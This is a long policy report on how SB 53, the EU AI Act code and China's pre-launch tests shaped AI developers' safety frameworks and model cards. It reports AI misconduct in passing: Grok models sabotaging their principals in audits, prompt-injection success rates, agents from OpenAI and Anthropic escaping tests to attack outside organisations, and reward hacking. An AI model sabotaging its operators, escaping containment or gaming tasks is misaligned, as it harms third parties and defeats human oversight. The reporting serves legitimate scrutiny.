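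xAI made its release rule stricter in one respect. It wrote that it would release a model only if it determined that the risks were acceptable, and it removed the passage about benefits outweighing a bad benchmark result. But it also removed both numerical limits, and the final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

Suppose xAI released another model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Under the December framework, an outsider could have compared that score with the 50% limit and accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Under the June framework, xAI could reply that it had considered the score along with other evidence and found the risk acceptable. An outsider would find that very hard to disprove without access to the company's records.

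SB 53 gives companies a reason to remove numerical limits, but that does not show that xAI removed its limits to avoid enforcement. The limits were crude, and a judgement based on several kinds of evidence could be better than a single pass mark. xAI also refers to "risk tiers" in the June text, so it may have more specific limits that it has not published. The EU's AI Office may be able to see them, because it receives documents from the code's signatories.

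Removing the only two numerical limits was probably a material change to the framework. If so, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. The June document doesn't explain why xAI removed the limits, though xAI could have published its reasons separately.

### Release dates and model cards

xAI's model cards have generally come closer to the release date over time, but the improvement has not been steady.

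| Model | Public release | Date on the card | Delay | Safety tests in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Refusals, jailbreaks, misuse and hijacking of agents, dishonesty, sycophancy, political bias, biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion |
| Grok 4.20 | Mid-February 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | About seven weeks | Mostly the same, without political bias; adds overconfidence and an audit for harmful behaviour such as sabotage |
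| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | Refusals, jailbreaks, child safety, self-harm, dishonesty, sycophancy, bias, biology, chemistry, hacking |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None | Mostly the same, without bias; adds longer jailbreak attempts and more tests of biology and hacking |

Some trade press reported that the two latest models had no model cards. In July, Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, wrote that the company had released Grok 4.5 without a model card or any safety benchmarks. That was probably true at the time, since the model launched on 8 July (Reuters, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, 2026) and SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated six days later.

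The claim that Grok 4.6 was released without a model card is less credible. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called it the second release in a row without a card, although the card for Grok 4.5 had existed for almost a month. Forkast credits its July article to a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI system may have written it. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is dated the day the model was released. That date does not prove when the card went online, but there is no good evidence that it was late.

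SB 53 requires developers to publish reports by the time they release a model, so xAI's six-day delay for Grok 4.5 looks like a violation. This assumes that xAI trained the model with enough computation for the law to apply and did not publish the required information elsewhere on launch day. xAI has not disclosed how much computation it used, but Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4 above the law's threshold, so Grok 4.5, which is newer and more capable, is probably above it too.

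Grok 4.20 is harder to judge because xAI first offered it to the public as a beta. The law exempts access that is mainly for development or evaluation. xAI could argue that a beta qualifies because it exists to find problems before the finished version comes out, and that its duty to report began only when the beta ended. The exemption would clearly cover access for the outside evaluators who tested an early version.

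The argument is weaker for a version that anyone can choose in an ordinary consumer app. Most people who use a beta want help with their own work and have no interest in evaluating the model. If the label were enough, a developer could avoid reporting for as long as it called the model a beta. No court has decided the question yet, but one would probably consider who could use the model, whether they paid for it and how the company advertised it. By that test, a widely available beta would usually count as deployment, and the card for Grok 4.20 would have been about seven weeks late.

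xAI's record before SB 53 took effect makes the law look even less effective at producing reports on time. Its card for Grok 4 Fast is dated 19 September 2025 and its card for Grok 4.1 (xAI, 2025) is dated 17 November, the days those models were released. So the company could already publish cards on time before California required it, and it published at least one late after the law took effect.

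### What the newer cards leave out

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains the company's most informative tests of how a model behaves. In an automated audit, one AI system built detailed scenarios to tempt Grok into harmful behaviour. Grok 4.20 acted against the people it was working for in 14% of the sabotage scenarios, compared with 23% for Grok 4. But when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI explained that the newer model was better at following instructions, including bad ones. Outside evaluators also tested an early version for deception and scheming, although xAI did not name them or publish their findings.

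The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 include no such audit. They also omit two public tests on which xAI's results had been getting worse. In AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks, Grok 4 complied with 14% of requests, Grok Code Fast 1 with 17% and Grok 4.20 with 30%. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent is working with. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, 27% against Grok Code Fast 1 and 33% against Grok 4.20. xAI may have had good reasons for switching to other tests, but the change makes it impossible to tell whether it fixed these problems. The omission is more serious because xAI promotes the newer models mainly as agents.

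The newer cards also do not match the June framework on harmful manipulation, one of its four main risks. xAI had tested Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 for this by having them try to trick another model into saying a secret word, but it reported no comparable test for Grok 4.5 or 4.6.

The measured dishonesty rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but much of the drop could come from changes to the test. For Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, because playing a role is not lying, but it means the new figure cannot be compared with the old ones. The test had been a condition of release in December. By July it no longer was, and xAI described it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

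In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reported that the model scored below the June framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. Readers cannot check this because the framework contains no numbers for those thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, more than four times the example limit in the original draft and about three times the experts' average.

The newer cards do have strengths. They cover child safety and self-harm, and they distinguish what a model can do without safeguards from what it will do with them. For Grok 4.6, xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version and reported that their findings on hacking agreed with its own. Five days after the release, however, xAI corrected the published results of several tests, including those for self-harm and dishonesty. It had also revised the Grok 4.5 card within a week. The original version of that card gave Anthropic's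 Opus 4.8, which had refused the tasks, a hacking score of zero. SpaceXAI's revised *Model Card* (2026) changed this to 78.1%, measured without safeguards, and added two models that scored higher than Grok 4.5, which had led the original chart.

### A lower grade and a lawsuit

xAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index fell from D to F in the summer 2026 edition, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh, even though the institute also found that its framework had become fuller.

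These findings are compatible because the framework is only one of the things the index grades, and a longer document would not make up for poor results elsewhere. The grade also predates the June framework and the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. However, it covers a period when SB 53 already applied, and xAI's overall standing worsened during it. The law may still have helped, since the grade could have fallen further without it.

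At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over another transparency law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their models' training data. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. At about the same time, it added a disclosure under AB 2013 to the end of its new safety framework. The disclosure gives little detail. xAI wrote that it used public internet data, data from users and other companies, and data it generated itself, totalling between trillions and tens of trillions of tokens (pieces of text), but it did not name any datasets.

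xAI brought this case against AB 2013 while declaring in the same week that it complied with SB 53. One likely reason is the difference in cost. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety rules and can redact trade secrets. A detailed account of training data could help competitors and expose xAI to copyright claims. The company seems to have accepted the transparency law that required little of it and resisted the one that could have required much more.

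### Law, criticism, customers and the merger

The law is clearly responsible for some of the wording in xAI's frameworks, which copy SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, use the EU code's terms and cite the code in footnotes. The timing is also consistent with the law's influence. The December version appeared two days before SB 53 took effect in California, and the June version about five weeks before the European Commission could begin to fine providers of general-purpose models.

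It is less certain that the law produced the first framework and model card in August 2025. They came less than three weeks after the AI Act's duties began, and xAI mentioned in the card that Grok 4 was available in the EU. But they also came about five weeks after the public criticism of Grok 4's release. Criticism from watchdogs had not been enough earlier, when xAI missed both the Seoul deadline and its own deadline in May. The main new factor in August was a legal duty, so the EU's rules probably mattered more, although Grok 4 drew more attention than xAI's missing framework ever had.

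Criticism had even less effect on how xAI responded to bad results. The company did not withdraw Grok Code Fast 1 when The Information reported the breach. It kept the 50% limit in its December framework and removed that limit six months later.

European rules may also help explain the date of the Grok 4.5 card. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that the model was not available in the EU at launch and that the company expected to release it there in mid-July. The card is dated 14 July, so xAI may have published it as part of its paperwork for Europe. This inference rests only on timing, but a company mainly concerned about California's deadline would have published on 8 July.

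Customers could have influenced the newer cards more than the law did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as more a tool for coding and office work than a consumer chatbot, and businesses often want documentation before they buy. xAI wrote that the Grok 4.6 card was mainly meant to describe the model's capabilities and show where it was most useful. About 21 pages cover capabilities and 11 cover hacking, weapons and other safety topics, whereas almost all of the Grok 4.20 card is about safety. Cloud companies also help circulate this information. Microsoft directed buyers of Grok 4 to xAI's card, and AWS (2026) began offering Grok 4.6 to US government customers 16 days after its release, with a model card in its own user guide.

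Still, customers do not seem to have demanded particularly good safety results. Microsoft's own tests had found Grok 4 less aligned than the alternatives, but it sold the model with a published warning and left the decision to buyers.

The effect of the merger is the hardest to isolate. xAI had published three versions of its framework before SpaceX bought it, and the June 2026 version follows the EU code too closely for the merger to be the main explanation. The merger may still have contributed, because SpaceX sold shares to the public in the same month that xAI adopted the new framework. A listed company usually has more lawyers and compliance staff than a start-up, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. That could explain why the new framework was more thorough and why it contained no numbers that the company might later fail to meet.

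## Europe's code of practice: Meta refused, Mistral signed

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign any of it, and Mistral signed all of it. A year later, Meta had published a fuller safety framework and Mistral still had none. A signature on the code is therefore a poor guide to what a company does, partly because the law applies to companies that don't sign as well.

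### The law and the code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic duties of all providers, which are to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

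The AI Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models. Providers must test these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act makes testing compulsory, whereas SB 53 requires developers to describe their tests and keep their own promises.

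The Act does not say which tests to run, so the code supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must prove that it complies another way. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code, so even a company that refuses to sign can't entirely ignore the code.

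Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework that sets out how much risk it will accept. For each model, it identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with its limits. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. By the time of release, it normally sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. After that, it must monitor the model and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

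The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or the company can't find anyone qualified. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of what a company might write, has sections on the testing team's qualifications and the resources it needs. These requirements could help developers that lack the expertise to test properly.

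A signatory has less freedom to choose easy tests than a developer under SB 53. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that ran only a quick benchmark while its competitors ran trials with novices would have to explain why the benchmark was enough. Signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable. xAI's framework of June 2026 follows the code closely and contains no numerical limits.

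The public sees less of this than it would under California's law. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A missing public document therefore does not prove that a company has broken the European rules.

### Larger fines, a year later

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Hill notes that models on the market before the duties took effect have a further year, until August 2027. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

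For a large company, this penalty is much larger than California's, and large enough to affect its decisions. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, and 3% of that is almost $5 billion. In the earlier example, proper testing cost $20 million. A firm facing a $5 billion fine would find that worthwhile if the chance of being fined were above about 0.4%. The chance would need to be higher in practice, because the Commission is unlikely to start with the maximum fine.

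Signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Mistral, Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Microsoft. TechInformed reports that xAI described parts of the code as "overreach" and that no Chinese company signed.

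The table compares signatures with the grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The last column covers safety frameworks only.

| Company | Chapters signed | Public safety framework by July 2026? | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | All | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | All (signed by Google) | Yes | C |
| Meta | None | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Safety only | Yes | D |
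| Z.ai | None | No | D- |
| Alibaba | None | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | No | F |
| Mistral | All | No | F |

Four of the five companies that signed the safety chapter have a public framework, compared with one of the four that did not sign. The difference is entirely due to the three Chinese companies, which did not sign and have no public framework. Among the other six, the only one without a framework signed the chapter.

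### Meta's refusal and its new framework

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal in July 2025. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and that Europe was heading "down the wrong path" on AI. The refusal fits Meta's lobbying record. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index reports that Meta lobbied to limit the AI Act's safety rules in 2022 and 2023. Meta then lobbied against SB 1047 in California, and groups affiliated with it opposed the RAISE Act in New York. It took no public position on SB 53, which required much less of it.

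Meta may also have had a practical objection. It was known for releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't easily monitor how people use such a model or withdraw it after an incident, so some of the code's requirements would have been harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta had published more detail on how it identifies risks and how they could lead to harm, added provisions on loss of control, and extended its rewards for outsiders who report flaws to cover some catastrophic risks. The institute still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta followed the framework. It also listed Meta among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause.

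Meta's testing shows less sign of improvement. In the 2026 index, Meta received a D+ for risk assessment, which covers the tests a company has carried out, not its promises. That is one step below its grade for frameworks. The gap is small, but it is consistent with Meta having improved its documents more than its testing.

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place overstates the change, because its overall grade rose only from D to D+. The two companies it overtook both fell over the same period, xAI from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-. Z.ai's new score was 0.88, and a plain D is worth 1.0 on the institute's scale, so Meta would probably have come fourth even with an unchanged grade.

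### What best explains Meta's change

The institute connects the fuller frameworks at Meta and four other companies with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. It is harder to say which law mattered more. All five companies are American or have an American parent, so California's SB 53 obviously concerned them. Mistral, which is based in Paris and most exposed to European law, published nothing, so SB 53 looks like the stronger influence.

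The comparison has weaknesses. Mistral's models may be too small for the Act's strictest duties, and xAI's latest framework clearly follows the European code. Whether SB 53 covers Meta is also uncertain. Epoch AI's count of models above California's threshold included none from Meta, but that count is almost certainly too low.

The content of Meta's framework also doesn't settle whether Meta modelled it on the European code, because both laws require developers to address loss of control. Harmful manipulation is a better clue, since the code covers it and SB 53 does not. The institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation to its framework but does not list this among Meta's improvements, which is slight evidence that Meta did not model its framework on the code.

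Refusing to sign may even have given Meta a stronger reason to write a more detailed framework. Signatories can point to the code, but Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate, which is difficult with a thin framework.

Meta's strategy was changing too. At the end of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A company that keeps control of its models can promise safeguards that would be impossible for an open release. This helps explain why Meta could promise more, but four companies that had not made this change also expanded their frameworks.

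Public criticism is the least convincing explanation. Watchdogs had criticised Meta since its first framework appeared, and the institute accuses the company of suppressing dissent, in part by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta did answer the institute's survey, so it cares somewhat about its grade. The legal deadlines probably led Meta to write the fuller framework, and the new strategy made it easier to write.

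### Mistral's signature and its missing framework

A week before the code came out, Mistral joined other European companies in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. It then became one of the first developers to say it would sign. This suggests Mistral signed because that was the easiest way to deal with a law it could not delay, although it may also have wanted to show European customers that it was a responsible supplier.

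Mistral received an F in five of the index's six areas and a D- for sharing information. Its overall score was 0.33, about half of xAI's. The institute explains that Mistral had published no full safety framework or governance structure, its models did badly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders "consistently" played down or dismissed frontier risk. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at almost any mental task. A company that takes this view has little reason to look for signs that its models are becoming dangerous.

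Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the grade may not reflect tests that Mistral ran privately. The poor benchmark results, however, don't depend on what a company discloses.

Mistral has published mostly technical documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that Mistral's 3-series models, released in December 2025, came with a section on the data used for training and testing. This section was not the meaningful public summary that the Act requires. The Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero on explaining how it acquires data and quoted its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

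That secrecy also makes it difficult to tell whether the strictest rules apply. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters (those used for each token) times the number of training tokens. Mistral Large 3, the largest of the December models, has 41 billion active parameters. It would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations if Mistral trained it on about 41 trillion tokens. That is a large but plausible amount of text, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

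Mistral's signature on the safety chapter doesn't resolve this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may sign that chapter even if it has no systemic-risk model and does not plan to build one. Smaller open models are also exempt from some of the paperwork. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* excluded them from the transparency chapter, unless they posed systemic risk, but not from the copyright chapter.

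The missing framework has several possible explanations. Mistral's models may fall below the limit, in which case it doesn't need one. It may have sent a framework to the AI Office without publishing it, or it may have signed the code and not followed it. The AI Office should know which is true, but customers and researchers don't.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office has few staff for its work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that about 40 of its roughly 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. A regulation that came into force on 10 August sets out how the office evaluates models and conducts cases that could end in a fine, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

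The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the previous year's supervision as "very cooperative" and reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

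Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright but put its safety questions only to some of the most advanced developers. The office asked those developers how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Companies that ignore a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

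The Commission has not said which providers received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that not every provider had received one, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether the Commission had contacted them.

The AI Office next sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the office documents about the attacks, but that the office found the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

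By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

A formal case would have to address whether the AI Act applies at all, since it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, cites the Commission's view that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would also achieve little if the company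 had never released it. The Commission's best argument may be that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but no court has tested it.

The Commission has not publicly told any laggard to write a safety framework or run a missing test. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies closest to a formal investigation, have the two highest grades in the index. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, but the reports of planned investigations do not include Meta. A new regulator can reasonably start with well-known incidents, but a company that runs few tests and discloses little may produce no such incident and so attract less attention than a more careful competitor.

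### How signatories treated the duties they disliked

The duty to publish a summary of training data is a useful test of whether a rule changes what companies publish, because most leading developers were not already doing this. Companies also had a reason to resist, since a detailed summary could help competitors and copyright holders. Open Future found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had all signed the code, released models without a meaningful summary after the duty began. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed summaries, but the leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions.

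Many developers still provided little or nothing by August 2026, according to Euractiv. So for a year, a legal duty that nobody could enforce had little effect on companies that did not want to comply, even those that had promised to. Safety frameworks spread more easily over the same period, probably because the leading companies already had them. Some of the August requests went to developers that had not published the required summary. If they now publish it, that will be fairly good evidence that enforcement made the difference.

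Much less is known about testing. Uuk describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers, who warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to check what companies report about computation and test results. The AI Office has the power to run its own evaluations but has not announced any results. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Mistral began testing for dangerous abilities after it signed, or whether Meta's fuller framework led to better tests.

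OpenAI's reporting of incidents has been uneven. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face under the AI Act, which is more than California's law required. But Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which sets deadlines for such reports. Both incidents happened before the AI Office could fine anyone, so the lack of enforcement doesn't fully explain the difference.

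Signatories also promise to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. It gave its own framework as the reason, and the attack on Hugging Face is a more obvious cause than the threat of a European fine, though the timing suggests that enforcement may have played a part. No company has said that the AI Act made it cancel or delay a release because of a test result.

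Signing has not prevented harm to other organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the code, and models from all three broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. There might have been more incidents without the code. Counting incidents is also not a fair way to compare these three companies with Mistral, because the three have more capable models and may run more tests in which an agent can escape.

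## China's compulsory tests before launch

In practice, China requires developers to get approval before they release chatbots and other AI services to the public. Neither California nor the EU requires approval before a model is released. Developers in China must test these services before launch, and officials can test them too. The tests mainly cover politically sensitive, offensive or illegal content, and barely cover biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. China is therefore a useful place to study what a rule changes, because the same companies face a strict rule on some subjects and almost none on others.

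### How a developer registers a chatbot

China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot or image generator. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

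For older recommendation algorithms, this requirement was the simple duty to register that it appears to be, but the CAC added a much harder procedure for generative AI. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedure, based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The developer submits a report on its own tests, along with its test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. It also gives the provincial regulator an account to try out the unreleased model. If officials are not satisfied, the developer adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes more than once.

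Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The interviews suggest that it does for public chatbots, since officials can withhold their acceptance indefinitely. The procedure has changed often, but generative AI products still needed both filings in 2026 (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

### The tests and their pass marks

The details come from a technical standard that the committee TC260 first published in February 2024 as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is officially only a recommendation, but the Future of Life Institute explains that regulators use it to judge whether a company has met the binding rules, so developers have little choice but to follow it.

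China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The table shows the minimum requirements for testing a model's answers.

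| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a developer wants to launch a chatbot and draws the smallest samples allowed. Staff find that 940 of 1,000 answers are acceptable and software finds 930, so the chatbot passes the first test. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%, and passes again. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%, so it fails. The developer then has to make it less cautious without pushing the other scores below their pass marks.

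The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so the chatbot has to discuss some sensitive topics acceptably. The developer's staff must also check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and 96% of those items must be acceptable.

*China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, as saying that provincial regulators often demand scores above these minimums. NetEase recommends a refusal rate of at least 97% and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The invented chatbot's 288 refusals would be three short of the 97% rate.

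The standard is weaker on rare but serious failures because it pools all the risks into one score. For some risks, such as harm to a person's health, a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, so a model could fail all ten and lose just one percentage point. Testers also don't have to try jailbreaks, so a model that answers direct questions safely can pass even if it gives unsafe answers when someone rephrases them.

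Developers run the standard's tests themselves. They can hire an outside agency to do so, but almost none had by 2024. Officials, or possibly contractors they pay, then run separate tests and do not disclose the questions. These checks make it riskier for a developer to invent its results than it would be under SB 53 or a voluntary framework. Training data is harder to check, and one technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can hide what they used.

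### Registrations, delays and penalties

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local regulators had registered another 955 applications that use a model already on the national list. The national total had risen from 64 services by December 2023 (Cui, 2025) to 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

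The CAC does not publish refusals, and a company cannot formally fail because it can always adjust its model and reapply. In May 2024, one Chinese news outlet estimated that developers had registered about 45% of the country's 305 models. That share is not a pass rate, because research institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

The evidence of delay is stronger. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that the process typically takes two to five months, far longer than any delay that safety testing is known to have caused under California's or Europe's rules. But the burden falls mostly on a company's first launch. The registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, and most updates aren't listed. Under the standard, developers are supposed to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but a much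 more capable version may still reach the public with less official scrutiny than the original.

Companies have strong reasons to register. The Future of Life Institute lists penalties including fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and suspension of the service. Regulators can also spot an unregistered chatbot easily, because every AI application must display the name and registration number of its model. In July 2026, the CAC said a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Products can break the rules in many ways, so the figure does not show how many developers skipped the tests.

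### What DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai do beyond the rules

These three companies have no published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". The table compares their grades with those of two American companies. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents, and "risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities.

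| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | D- |

The Chinese companies got better grades on current harms, which their government's tests partly cover, than on dangerous abilities, which those tests mostly do not cover. Meta and xAI show the opposite pattern. This is what one would expect if companies met a compulsory standard and did no more. But the grades are only rough evidence, because reviewers marked Meta and xAI down for incidents involving children as well as for how their models behaved in tests. DeepSeek also did badly on the safety benchmarks, so registration does not guarantee a good result even on current harms.

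The institute found no tests for biological or chemical risks, automated AI research or scheming in the documents for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai published a hacking score for GLM-5, but to advertise the model's ability rather than assess its danger.

The companies may test more than they publish. Chinese developers show their results to regulators, and the institute accepts that they may make few voluntary promises partly because they look to the government for standards. But its reviewers called deferring entirely to official guidance "complete passivity". As of June 2026, no binding national rule required tests for these more extreme risks, so the companies probably were not routinely sending such results to the CAC instead of publishing them.

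Alibaba's publications describe safety mainly as controlling content. In a 2024 white paper, the company argued that much of the risk comes from users who try to provoke bad answers, and that controlling users is among the most effective remedies. It also asked for looser rules on training data and more reliance on restricting model outputs. Alibaba already finds the compulsory tests burdensome, so it has little reason to volunteer for harder ones.

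Some developers are exceptions and do safety work that no Chinese rule appears to require. The institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing how its models misbehave and Z.ai for building some safety research into its products. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, covered DeepSeek's work in October 2026 on agents that earn high scores without properly doing their tasks.

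### Censored in Chinese, easy to jailbreak

Independent tests show that Chinese models censor content, which is what the rules most emphasise. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rate in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

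The difference between languages suggests that Moonshot censored its model mainly for the audience that China's regulators care about. The company's general attitude to safety would not easily explain this difference. The registration tests are probably not the only cause, because other Chinese laws already prohibit much of the same content online. But the tests let officials check models before launch and give developers a reason to train the model itself to avoid such content.

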